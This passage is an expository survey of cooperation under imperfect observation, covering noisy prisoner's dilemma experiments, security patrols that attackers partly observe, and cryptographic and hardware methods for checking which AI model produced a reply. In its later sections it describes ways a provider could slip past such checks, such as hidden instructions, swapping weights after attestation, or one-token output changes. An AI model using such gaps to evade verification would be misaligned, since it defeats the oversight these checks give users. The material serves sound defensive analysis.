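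With a benefit of 3, always defecting is the only equilibrium, and people cooperated 32% of the time in the last four games. With the higher benefits, which allow cooperative equilibria, they cooperated 49%, 61% and 59% of the time. The researchers also varied the error rate at the highest benefit.

| Benefit four times the cost | No errors | Errors of 1/16 | Errors of 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |
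| Kept cooperating after the partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Returned to cooperation after punishing | 19% | 47% | 32% |

Errors made people slower to punish and quicker to forgive, and an error rate of 1/16 did not visibly reduce cooperation. Many people said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an accident. The most common cooperative strategies waited for two or three consecutive rounds with a defection before punishing. Few people played tit for tat, which does badly here because a single error can leave two tit for tat players taking turns defecting.

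One popular lenient strategy, defecting only after two defections in a row, loses to an opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating. But errors can make some lenient strategies safer. One such strategy is to cooperate until two consecutive rounds each contain a defection, and then defect forever. Without errors, an opponent could defect in the first round without being punished. With errors, that defection is riskier, because a single error in the next round could trigger permanent punishment. At the highest benefit and an error rate of 1/8, this strategy is an equilibrium, although it isn't one without errors.

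Between 14% and 29% of people seem to have always defected, depending on the benefit of cooperating. In the versions with cooperative equilibria, they earned less than the cooperators. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, made by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and classes it as successful.

Errors in that experiment changed the payoffs as well as the information, since a misfired move actually hurt the other player. Aoyagi and colleagues separated the two effects. They recruited 206 people at New York University for a repeated prisoner's dilemma that continued with probability 0.9, with a benefit 3.8 times the cost. One group saw each other's moves exactly. In the other two groups, a signal of each move was wrong 10% of the time. Players in one of these groups saw both signals, while players in the other saw only the signal about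 their partner. Average payoffs from each pair of moves were the same in all three groups.

| Last four games | Exact observation | Public signals | Private signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |

People with private signals cooperated as often as people with exact observation. The difference between public and private signals over all rounds wasn't statistically significant, although it looks large. Cooperation was significantly higher with public signals than with exact observation, but results from earlier experiments differed on the direction of this effect.

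The groups reached these rates with different strategies. None of the most common cooperative strategies was lenient under exact observation, but all of them were when signals were noisy. Players with private signals were less forgiving than those with public ones. Leniency was valuable because if everyone had switched to permanent defection after the first bad public signal, they would have kept only 37% of the gains from cooperation. The published version, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), concludes that such changes in strategy reduce the harm from noise.

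People don't seem to be playing Ely and Välimäki's simplest equilibrium, however. It requires players to respond more strongly to signals as the signals become less accurate, because otherwise their partners have too little reason to cooperate. In the example above, the difference between *p* and *q* is 0.47, but with exact observation it would be 0.35. Aoyagi and colleagues found that people responded more strongly to exact observation than to noisy signals, and an earlier experiment by Hitoshi Matsushima and Tomohisa Toyama found the same pattern with two levels of noise. One would expect this if people simply trust good evidence more.

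### Strangers who see a few past actions

Cooperation is harder when people change partners every round. In theory, a group can sustain it without records if everyone who meets a defector defects from then on, because a defection then spreads until it harms the person who started it. But one person who defects regardless is enough to ruin this arrangement. In experiments by John Duffy and Jack Ochs, which Aoyagi and colleagues describe, groups of 6 and 14 couldn't sustain cooperation this way, even where the theory allowed it.

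*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) tested five small open models. Several cooperated more than 80% of the time even when opponents were shuffled, compared with an average of 28.5% for humans. This isn't evidence that the models can handle faulty records, because a player who always cooperates never punishes anyone by mistake but also does nothing to deter defection.

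*Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) studies strangers who see a small random sample of their partner's past actions toward others. Nearly everyone is patient and self-interested, but a few people follow fixed habits, so a bad record is some evidence of how a partner will behave.

Whether cooperation can last depends on whether defecting gains more against a cooperator or against a defector. If it gains more against a cooperator, self-interested people prefer to defect against partners with good records, because those partners are likely to cooperate. People therefore treat someone who always defects at least as well as anyone else, and cooperation collapses no matter how many past actions they see.

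Cooperation can last in the opposite case, where defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator. In one of Heller and Mohlin's examples, two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −3. Defecting therefore gains 1 against a cooperator and 3 against a defector. Each player sees two of the partner's past actions, and the few players with fixed habits cooperate half the time. In equilibrium, everyone else cooperates if they see no defections and defects if they see two. If they see one, a sixth of them defect.

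One sixth is the fraction at which the gain from defecting against a partner with one visible defection equals the expected future loss. Such a partner is unreliable a third of the time, so he will defect with probability 1/6, and defecting against him gains 3 × 1/6 + 1 × 5/6, or 1.33. On average, two future partners will see that defection and a sixth of them will defect in response. Each response lowers the defector's payoff by 4, so the expected loss is also 1.33. Defecting against a partner with a clean record gains only 1, so cooperating is better. A partner with two visible defections is almost certainly unreliable, and defecting against him gains 2, which is more than the expected loss.

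If nobody punished a single defection, people could defect occasionally at almost no risk, because two rare defections would rarely appear in the same sample. If everybody punished it, each defection would cause two more on average and cooperation would break down. The mixture also corrects itself, since strict people do better than lenient ones when strict people are too few and worse when they are too many. Heller and Mohlin add that the results hold despite errors in what people observe, provided a few people have fixed habits. People in the model can't tamper with their own records.

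If people see only one past action, cooperation also requires that the gain from defecting against a cooperator be smaller than the value of mutual cooperation, because someone who always defects still meets partners who overlook a single bad report.

What the record contains matters as much as its length.

| What people see of at least two past encounters | When cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| The partner's action | Defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator |
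| Only whether both cooperated | Defecting against a cooperator gains less than half of what the cooperator loses |
| Both players' actions | The same condition |
| The partner's action, but only if the other player cooperated | In every prisoner's dilemma |

The condition in the second row is needed because each defection spoils two records, the defector's and the victim's. If the temptation to defect is large, deterrence requires more than half a retaliation per spoiled record on average. Each defection then causes more than one further defection, so defection spreads.

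The prisoner's dilemma used so far is on the borderline in the first row, because defecting gains 1 whatever the other player does. Cooperation is possible there, but mutual defection is the only evolutionarily stable outcome. The game does meet the second condition, since a defector gains 1 and his victim loses 3, so cooperation is more secure if strangers see only that an encounter went wrong than if they see what their partner did. This is because punishing a likely defector damages the punisher's own record when it shows every action, but does no further damage when it shows only that the encounter failed and the partner was going to defect anyway. A record that leaves out what people did to defectors avoids this damage in every prisoner's dilemma.

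## Security patrols that attackers observe only partly

Someone planning to attack a guarded building also has to judge from a sample of past actions, for instance by watching the guards for a few weeks to estimate where they are likely to be. Since 2007, security agencies in the United States have used software that randomises their patrols. At Los Angeles International Airport, the police use a program called ARMOR to decide where to set up checkpoints and take their dogs. Most work on such patrols assumes that attackers know the patrol probabilities exactly.

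*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) defines the underlying model, called a security game. A defender assigns a limited number of guards to targets, and an attacker picks one target. A guard at that target helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The defender commits to a random allocation, and the attacker learns its probabilities before he chooses, but not where the guards will be that day.

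### Why the best patrol sits on an edge

Suppose a defender has one guard, who can protect either a bank or a depot each day. If the attacker strikes a guarded target, neither side gains or loses anything.

| Target, if unguarded | Attacker gains | Defender loses |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 3 | 10 |
| Depot | 1 | 1 |

If the guard is at the bank with probability *p*, the attacker expects 3(1 − *p*) from the bank and *p* from the depot. He therefore attacks the bank if *p* is below 75% and the depot if it is above.

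The defender would much rather the attacker chose the depot. When he does, she loses *p* on average, because that is how often the depot is unguarded. She therefore wants the lowest *p* that doesn't send him to the bank, which is 75%. At exactly 75% he is indifferent between the two targets, and the standard solution, called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that he breaks the tie in her favour by attacking the depot. She then loses 0.75 on average, compared with 2.5 if he attacked the bank.

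Korzhyk and colleagues explain that the assumption about ties only makes the optimum well defined. The defender could guard the bank 75.1% of the time, and the attacker would then strictly prefer the depot. This works if the attacker knows her probabilities exactly, but nobody can detect a difference of a tenth of a percentage point by watching a building for a month.

### Attackers who count guards

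In *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, Vidya Muthukumar and Anant Sahai let the follower see *N* independent plays of the leader's strategy. They assume that he doesn't know the leader's payoffs and so can't work out what she would choose. Instead, he treats the frequencies he counts as the true probabilities and responds to those. This makes him a face-value follower, unlike Bagwell's follower, who would ignore the count because he already knows what the leader will do.

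The next table applies this to the bank and the depot, with ties still going the defender's way.

| Days the attacker watches | Defender's loss if she guards the bank 75% of the time | Best rate for guarding the bank | Her loss at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.42 | 87% | 0.89 |
| 100 | 1.53 | 83% | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 1.60 | 79% | 0.79 |
| Exact observation | 0.75 | 75% | 0.75 |

At 75%, longer surveillance increases her loss. However long he watches, his count is too low nearly half the time, and even a tiny shortfall makes him attack the bank. Her loss is smaller with short samples only because they produce more exact ties. As the number of days grows, her loss approaches 1.63, halfway between the losses from the two attacks. It drops to 0.75 only if he knows the rate exactly.

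Muthukumar and Sahai prove that this happens whenever a leader with two actions has a mixed Stackelberg strategy and her payoff jumps where the follower changes his reply. In one of their examples, the leader gets 0.5 with exact observation and an average of 0 after any odd number of observations, so her whole gain disappears.

A leader can also benefit when the follower has few observations. In another example, a zero-sum game, she plays each of two actions half the time and would get 0.5 from a fully informed follower. A follower who has seen only one play concludes that she always takes the same action. Half the time this leads him to a reply that gives her 1 instead of 0.5, so she averages 0.75. Her gain shrinks from 0.25 to 0.09 after ten observations and to 0.01 after thirty, because he makes that mistake only when his estimate is badly wrong, which becomes rarer as he sees more plays.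 In a third example, which combines both effects, the leader again averages 0.75 after one observation, but from eight observations on she gets less than 0.5, and her payoff falls towards 0.25. This happens because large errors, which may help her, quickly become rare, while small errors near the edge still matter however many plays he sees.

The defender can fix this by moving away from the edge, as in the right-hand columns of the table. The margin has to exceed the typical error in the attacker's estimate, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. Muthukumar and Sahai construct such commitments for any number of actions, and prove that the shortfall from the Stackelberg payoff shrinks almost as fast as 1/√*N* once there are enough observations relative to the number of actions. No other commitment can do much better, since the most a leader can gain over the Stackelberg payoff also shrinks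 at least as fast as 1/√*N*. In their simulations of random security games with five targets, the adjusted commitments did much better on average than the Stackelberg commitment, even when the attacker had very many observations.

These calculations hold only if the attacker counts in the way the model assumes. A more cautious defender could guard the bank ten days out of eleven, or 91% of the time. She would then lose 0.91 on average whichever target he attacked, so his observations and reasoning would not affect her average loss. If he watches for only 20 days, the best rate in the table lowers that loss by only 0.02, which hardly justifies the risk of being wrong about him.

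### Planning for the attacker's mistakes

Earlier researchers modelled the attacker's errors more simply. Muthukumar and Sahai describe a 2010 paper by James Pita and colleagues, in which people who have seen little evidence partly keep assuming that every action is equally likely. Suppose the attacker's estimate gives 80% weight to what he should believe and 20% to an even split between the bank and the depot. A true rate of 75% then looks to him like 70%, and he attacks the bank. To make the rate look like 75%, the defender has to guard the bank at least 81.25% of the time. Pita and colleagues found significant gains from their method in extensive experiments. However, the error in their model is always the same, whereas an attacker who counts sometimes guesses too high and sometimes too low.

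In 2011, Zhengyu Yin and colleagues proposed a method that assumes only that the attacker's belief is within some distance of the truth. If he can be wrong by up to five percentage points, the defender can guard the bank 80% of the time and be sure of losing no more than 0.80. The same margin protects her against errors in execution. If the guard misses one shift in twenty, a planned rate of 75% falls to about 71%, and even an attacker with perfect information will choose the bank, whereas with a planned rate of 80% he still prefers the depot.

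*Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, by An, Kempe and colleagues, models the attacker's learning in more detail. He starts with a prior belief about the patrol, watches for a fixed number of days, and updates by Bayes' rule. An attacker at the Los Angeles airport might drive past the entrances on 20 days and strike a week later. The defender knows his prior and how long he will watch, but not when. Her algorithm first works out which target he would attack after each possible set of observations. His choice after a given set doesn't depend on her actual strategy, which affects only how likely he is to see that set. The algorithm then searches for the patrol probabilities that minimise her expected loss.

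In one of their examples, two targets are worth 1 and 0.99 to the attacker, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. He initially treats every possible patrol strategy as equally likely. If he watches for one day, her smallest possible expected loss is 0.497, the same as against an attacker who knows her strategy. If he watches for two days, it falls to 0.469, because he may see the guard once at each target, conclude that both are equally protected, and attack the more valuable one. She can exploit this by guarding that target 61% of the time.

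That plan depends on his watching for exactly two days. If he watches for only one, she loses 0.52, and if he learns the true probabilities, she loses 0.60. An and colleagues warn that such plans could backfire, but report that allowing for limited surveillance significantly improved the defender's results in their experiments, even with some uncertainty about how long the attacker watched. An's group later let the attacker decide whether another observation is worth its cost, as Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014) summarise in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*.

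An and colleagues' attacker uses Bayes' rule, but his prior ignores the defender's incentives. If he considered them, then after seeing one guard at each target he would expect her to guard the more valuable one more heavily, and her trick would fail.

### When watching makes no difference

If the attacker does reason about the defender's incentives but sees nothing of the patrol, the two in effect choose simultaneously. In the Nash equilibrium of the bank and depot example, the defender still guards the bank 75% of the time, and the attacker chooses the bank one time in eleven, just often enough to make the defender indifferent about where to put the guard. Her loss rises from 0.75 to 0.91, but no other patrol would do better against this attacker.

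Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in a large class of security games, every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy. These are games in which a guard who can cover a set of targets can also be assigned to cover any smaller part of it. There may be several Nash equilibria, but the defender can't choose the wrong one, because any of her equilibrium strategies is a best reply to any of the attacker's.

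The proof uses the fact that the defender's Nash strategies in a security game are those that minimize the attacker's best payoff. Suppose a Stackelberg strategy left the attacker with a higher payoff than a Nash strategy would. The defender could switch to a Nash strategy and then remove a little protection from the targets he had preferred, so that he still preferred them. Each of these targets would still have more protection than under the Stackelberg strategy, and she would be better off, so the Stackelberg strategy can't have been optimal. The condition is needed for the step that removes protection from some targets but not others.

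The airport's checkpoints satisfy this condition, since each covers one place. Air marshals don't, because they have to fly complete tours that return to where they started. In an example from the paper, one marshal can tour either flights 1 and 2 or two other flights that are never worth attacking.

| | Flight 1, marshal aboard | Flight 1, no marshal | Flight 2, marshal aboard | Flight 2, no marshal |
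|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 10 | 9 | −2 | −3 |
| Attacker | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

If the attacker can't observe the schedule, the marshal always flies the first tour, since protecting the other flights is pointless. The attacker then chooses flight 2 and the defender gets −2. If he can observe it, the defender sends the marshal on the other tour half the time. This makes flight 1 just as attractive to him as flight 2, and if he chooses flight 1 she gets 9.5. Marshals could in principle travel as ordinary passengers on flight 1, which would restore the condition, but Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the attacker would have to believe they would sit through a hijacking without intervening.

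The result also fails if the attacker can strike several targets at once. Suppose the defender would lose 10 from an attack on one site if it were unguarded and 9 if it were guarded. A guard there is useful mainly as a deterrent, and he can't deter an attacker who can't see him. If the attacker will strike that site anyway, the guard is more useful at another target. In one of the paper's examples with two simultaneous attacks, the defender loses 2 if the attacker observes her strategy and 10 if he doesn't.

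Korzhyk and colleagues tested how often this matters by generating 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings. With one attack at a time, the Stackelberg strategy was not a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games, even where the condition on schedules didn't hold. With two or three at a time, this happened far more often.

The defender often doesn't know whether the attacker can observe her. Korzhyk and colleagues propose a model in which the attacker has a known chance of learning her probabilities exactly and otherwise learns nothing. Korzhyk, Vincent Conitzer and Ronald Parr also studied this case in 2011. If the defender's Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy, she can use it in equilibrium whatever the attacker's chance of observing her. For other games, Korzhyk and colleagues suggest approximating her choice with a finite list of probabilities and solving the resulting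 larger game, but this quickly becomes slow.

In the air marshal example, flying the pointless tour half the time lowers the defender's payoff by 0.5 if the attacker isn't watching and raises it by 11.5 if he is. The tour is therefore worthwhile if the chance that he is watching exceeds 1 in 24, or about 4%. An attacker who sees nothing is then indifferent between the two flights and might still choose flight 2, so she gets her full 9.5 only if he also breaks the tie in her favour.

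### Measures that look the same from outside

An attacker may be able to count uniformed guards but not plain-clothes officers, however long he watches. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) divides the leader's actions into groups, and outsiders can see which group she uses but not which action she takes within it. She can build a reputation for how often she uses each group, but within a group she always takes the action that benefits her most, because nobody would notice. One of the paper's examples shows how much this can reduce her payoff.

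| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays *a* | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Leader plays *b* | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Leader plays *c* | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Leader plays *d* | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

If the follower sees nothing, the leader plays *a*, the follower replies with B, and the leader gets 2. If the follower can learn all her probabilities, she plays *a* and *b* half the time each, which makes him willing to play A, and she gets 6.5.

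Now suppose he can't tell *a* from *b*, or *c* from *d*. He won't believe a promise to play *b*, because *a* always gives her a higher payoff. To make A attractive to him, she has to use *d* instead. But *c* gives her more than *d* when he plays A, so *d* is believable only if he plays B at least half the time. In her best outcome, she plays *a* and *d* equally often and he plays A and B equally often. Her payoff is then 3.5, which is 1.5 more than if he saw nothing. Full observation would have added 4.5.

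Finding such a solution is computationally hard in general, even when each group contains only two actions. It becomes easy if a trusted mediator can privately recommend an action to each player and afterwards reveal the leader's recommendation. The leader must not know the follower's recommendation, since she could exploit it by switching to another action in the same group without anyone noticing.

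Conitzer also studied how the leader's payoff grows as the follower can distinguish more of her actions. In some games, hiding the difference between any two actions destroys almost the whole gain from commitment, while in others, letting the follower distinguish just two groups of actions provides almost all of it. In randomly generated games, most of the gain came from distinguishing the first two groups, which suggests that a defender doesn't need to make every security measure visible. However, these simulations included the mediator and used random payoffs, so they are only weak evidence about real patrols.

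### Whether to keep patrols secret

A defender can keep secret where the guards are today, how often they visit each target, or both. Any random patrol depends on keeping today's positions secret. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) studies attackers who learn, from an insider or while approaching, whether a particular target is guarded at that moment. In the bank example, an attacker who learns this strikes whichever target is unguarded. If attackers learn this more than one time in ten, the defender does best to stop randomising, guard the bank every day and accept a loss of 1.

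Whether the defender should hide the probabilities is less obvious. Korzhyk and colleagues cite Zhuang and Bier (2010) on why defenders might choose secrecy and deception. The case for secrecy is strongest in zero-sum games, where the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains. Her Stackelberg strategy already assumes the most harmful reply, so an attacker who makes mistakes can do no more harm than she planned for. If the attacker in the bank example gained 10 and 1 instead of 3 and 1, she would guard the bank 91% of the time, and both of them would be indifferent to which target he attacked.

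A defender can also use an attacker's ignorance to mislead him. Suppose there are 60 targets of almost equal value, six of them slightly more valuable than the rest, and she can guard three at a time. Against an attacker who knows her probabilities, she spreads the guards almost evenly and catches him about 5% of the time. If he watches for only two days, she can instead pick one of four rosters at random each day. Each roster covers three of the six best targets, and each of those targets appears on a different pair of rosters. He sees at most two rosters, so at least one of the six looks unguarded. He attacks it, and she catches him half the time.

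Blum and colleagues use a construction like this to show that hiding can be valuable when guards can cover many targets relative to the number of observations. Their main result is that the gain is otherwise small. In their zero-sum game, payoffs lie between −1 and 1, *m* guards each cover up to *d* targets, and the attacker makes *k* observations. A defender who plans for a fully informed attacker gives up at most an amount proportional to √(ln(*mdk*)/*k*). They conclude that agencies may not need special algorithms for limited surveillance.

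The theorem gives only a weak guarantee for realistic periods of surveillance. When one guard covers one target, the proof by Blum and colleagues limits the loss to about 0.45 after 100 observations and 0.17 after 1,000, on a scale of width 2. The true loss may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't establish that. Blum and colleagues also call the zero-sum assumption mild because several deployed systems use it, including the Coast Guard's. That use shows how designers have modelled attackers, but it is not evidence of what attackers want. Korzhyk and colleagues note that a terrorist may value a target for its publicity, and Blum and colleagues give an example of a game that isn't zero-sum in which their result fails.

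Outside zero-sum games, a defender often wants the attacker to know her probabilities. The air marshals' employer gets −2 if the schedule is secret and up to 9.5 if it isn't. Muthukumar and Sahai conclude that when the attacker has many observations, both sides benefit if he learns the defender's strategy more accurately. They suggest that she might therefore play more regularly than if she chose at random each time. The bank's guard, for example, could be there on exactly 15 days in every 20, in a random order. An attacker who watched a whole cycle would learn the exact rate, but if he kept watching for the first 19 days of the next cycle, he would also know where the guard would be on the 20th.

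The defender could instead announce the rate. If she said that she guards the bank 76% of the time and the attacker believed her, he would attack the depot and she would lose only 0.76. But she could then secretly move the guard to the depot every day and lose nothing. An attacker who knows her payoffs can work this out, so he has little reason to believe the announcement unless he can check it against the guards he sees or she can prove that she follows it.

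## Checking that disclosed code or a pledge is what runs

A defender could make her patrol rates more believable by publishing the program that draws up the rosters, but attackers would still need evidence that the guards follow those rosters. The same problem arises when players use programs that read each other's code. Even if Column's program analyzes Row's disclosed code perfectly, Row may be running different code.

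Suppose Row discloses a language model that will play the prisoner's dilemma for him. Column can rely on it only if four claims are true, and any one of them can be false even if the other three are true.

| Claim | How it can fail alone |
|---|---|
| The disclosed program is the one running | Row publishes a conditional cooperator and runs a defector |
| Column can predict what the program will do | Row runs the model he published, but nobody can tell from its billions of numbers how it will act |
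| Nothing outside the program decides the act | Row runs a well-understood model but adds a hidden instruction to defect, or changes its answer by hand |
| All this still holds when the program acts | Column checks everything on Monday and Row swaps the program on Tuesday |

### A signature from the chip

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, changes the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Column can compute the hash of the file Row disclosed, but he then needs evidence that Row's machine loaded a file with that hash.

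Remote attestation gets this evidence from the hardware. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, an area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. A typical check has four steps.

1. Column sends a random number, so that Row can't reuse an old report.
2. The hardware computes the hash of the program as the machine loads it.
3. The chip puts the hash and Column's number into a report and signs it with a key that never leaves the chip.
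4. Column traces the signature back to the chip's manufacturer and compares the hash with his own.

*EnclaveX* (2026) describes how this works on NVIDIA's Hopper graphics processors (GPUs). When the chip starts up, it creates a signing key and signs the public half with an identity key built into the device. An ordinary digital credential is no substitute because an agent can hold valid identity documents while running a compromised model, as *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out.

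If nobody has tampered with the chip, attestation is almost impossible to forge. A defecting program has a different hash, so the missed breach rate is practically zero. False alarms are more likely. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the evidence depends on how current the reference list of expected measurements is. If an honest Row installs a security update before Column updates his list, Row will look like a cheat. False alarms do limited harm, since a proof that nobody can fake can support some cooperation even if it often fails to arrive.

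Attestation also requires trust in the manufacturer. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, warns that attestation systems give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. If Row extracts a signing key this way, he can sign a report for any program he likes, so Column learns nothing from the report because it can look the same whatever Row runs. Attestation is therefore better evidence when Row rents a machine in someone else's data centre than when Row is a government with its own.

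Large models are another difficulty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that trusted execution on GPUs did not yet support work spread over multiple GPUs. The workshop summary describes current systems as generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes.

A report also covers only what the hardware measured, at the time of measurement. If the processor checks the weights and then copies them to a GPU, Row may be able to change them in between. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes preventing this by hashing the weights on the GPU that will use them, inside the same protected boundary. If the measured program reads its instructions from a separate file, Row can edit that file to make the program defect without changing the program's hash. The attested program should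 therefore contain its instructions and refuse any others.

Row could still ignore the program's answer unless the program itself controls the act. If the act is a payment, for example, the program can hold the only key to the account. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system in which key servers check a machine's attestation before releasing their shares of a key to it. Anthropic describes a similar safeguard for private data, in which only servers shown to be trustworthy can read the data.

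### Proof that a model produced a reply

A cryptographic proof of inference doesn't require trust in a chip. Row first publishes a commitment to his model's weights, a short string that fixes them without revealing them. Column sends a prompt, and Row returns the reply with a proof that the committed weights produce that reply from that prompt. The proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing else about the weights.

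Column can check such a proof with far less work than running the model. To see how, suppose Row claims that multiplying two square matrices, *A* and *B*, with 4,096 rows each, gives *C*. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion steps. Column can instead pick a random list of numbers, *r*, and check whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*, which takes about 50 million steps. If *C* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, and Row couldn't have prepared for an *r* he didn't know. Proof systems use related random checks for every step of the model, and the commitment lets Column make them without having the weights.

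These proofs have recently become much faster. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes in detail. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a similar system that doesn't hide the weights. For comparison, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports timings for an earlier system, zkLLM.

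| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 s for one inference | 0.18 MB | 2.4 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 18.8 MB | 17 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 s |

According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic says that another system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes) of the model that FlashProve handles. The two systems' times are only roughly comparable because the hardware differs.

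Proving still takes far more computation than running the model. FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as a standard engine needs to process the same text, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Solberg puts Sable's multiple at 41 to 50 and the price of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. A provider who handles many small requests could reduce the average cost by proving only those the client picks at random afterwards. If the provider cheats on a tenth of its replies, ten random checks have a 65% chance of catching it. The provider can't save this way when Column has to rely on a single important act.

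A valid proof is very strong evidence. Solberg calculates an error of about 2⁻¹⁰³ for each round of Sable's protocol, assuming that the cryptography is sound and the software implements it correctly. The second assumption matters in practice. For example, FlashProve's developers proved its security properties in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but Help Net Security reports that they don't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

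False alarms depend on which version of the model the provider serves. FlashProve and Sable prove replies from a version that uses only whole numbers, whereas providers normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds intermediate results. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's preferred token at every position. Solberg notes that FlashProve's preferred token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts. If these differences are independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in 1,000 times. Unless an honest provider serves the whole-number version, therefore, nearly every reply will fail an exact check.

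The proofs also differ in how much of a reply they cover. By default, FlashProve proves only the first token after the text it is given. That would be a poor check on an essay, but enough for a model that answers "cooperate" or "defect" directly after an agreed prompt. Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including any random choices of words. But it isn't zero-knowledge, and so could leak a secret model's weights; Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them.

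Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to keep ordinary floating-point arithmetic and to cover hidden prompts, which would help show that no secret instruction decided the act. The system checks random samples of the computation. If half of the computation is wrong, the probability that 105 samples all miss the errors is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even a provider who can try 2⁶⁴ times will almost certainly fail to pass the check.

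But the same settings tolerate errors in just under half of the computation, or violations of the sampling rule in just under half of the tokens. Changing "cooperate" to "defect" takes one token, so Row could reverse the act and still pass. Song says the system isn't meant to catch small changes to the output. It can therefore miss a broken pledge when the pledge depends on one word, however well it detects a provider who uses a cheaper model.

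### Running the computation again

If Column has the weights, he can run the model himself and compare the results, but the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. With four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum is rounded down. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. On a GPU, the order can depend on how many other requests the machine is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model, set to always pick its most probable token, produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs of the same prompt.

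Token-DiFR allows for this noise. Row and Column first agree on the model, its settings and a seed, a number that fixes the random choices. Column then feeds the prompt and Row's reply through his own copy of the model in a single pass, which is often three to five times as fast as generating text. At each position he works out which token the model should have chosen and how far below it Row's token scored. He averages these gaps and compares the result with a threshold based on honest runs.

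Honest runs match on more than 98% of tokens. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly separates honest replies from those of a model compressed to 4 bits per weight, which is often done to save money. Subtler changes typically take 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Karvonen and colleagues assess detection at a false alarm rate of 1%.

Column's checks work less well when he and Row may use different hardware. For the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, he could reliably detect a small increase in temperature, the setting that controls how random the replies are, from a few thousand tokens when the hardware matched, but not when it might differ.

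This is two-sided noise, and the missed breach rate depends on how Row cheats. It is close to zero if he substitutes a heavily compressed model, but much higher if he makes a change that looks like rounding error. If the answer were a single typical word, an honest Row would fail an exact comparison about 2% of the time. Conditional cooperation can easily tolerate that rate, provided that the model would clearly not have given the dishonest answer.

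Checking Row's act afterward can't inform a move that Column makes at the same time as Row, but it can still enforce Row's promise if Row has paid a deposit, like the forfeit in Schelling's house sale. Suppose defecting gains Row 1 and Column checks a tenth of his acts, with a false-alarm rate *f* of 2% and a missed-breach rate *m* of zero. The deposit must then be at least 10.2, and an honest Row loses about 0.02 per act on average to false alarms. Checking more often reduces the deposit needed but not this loss, which equals *f*/(1 − *m* − *f*), as it did for punishments in the repeated game.

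Engineers can also remove the noise. *EigenAI* describes a system in which honest runs match bit for bit, so checking whether the outputs are identical settles a dispute. *LLM-42* (2026) describes one that generates tokens at normal speed, then reruns them in a fixed order and rolls back any that differ before the user sees them. With such a system and the hardware and software it requires, Column can observe almost exactly whether the agreed computation produced the reply.

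Karvonen and colleagues also developed a faster check, which compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations. It detects 4-bit compression from two tokens. However, the check shows only that the right model processed the text, not that the model wrote it, so Row could write "defect" himself, run the model over his own text and pass.

### Testing a model from outside

A customer who has neither the weights nor a proof can only compare the service's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model, given the same prompts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this comparison as a two-sample test. One version measures how often two answers have the same character or token in the same position. If the same model produced all the answers, two answers from different sources should be about as similar as two from the same source.

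A customer needs many more answers to detect cheating if the provider cheats only some of the time. Suppose the advertised model begins its answer to a certain prompt with "Yes" 50% of the time, and a cheaper model does so 70% of the time. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the customer needs about 60 answers to have a 90% chance of catching a provider that sends every request to the cheaper model. If the provider sends only a fifth of requests there, the customer needs about 1,600.

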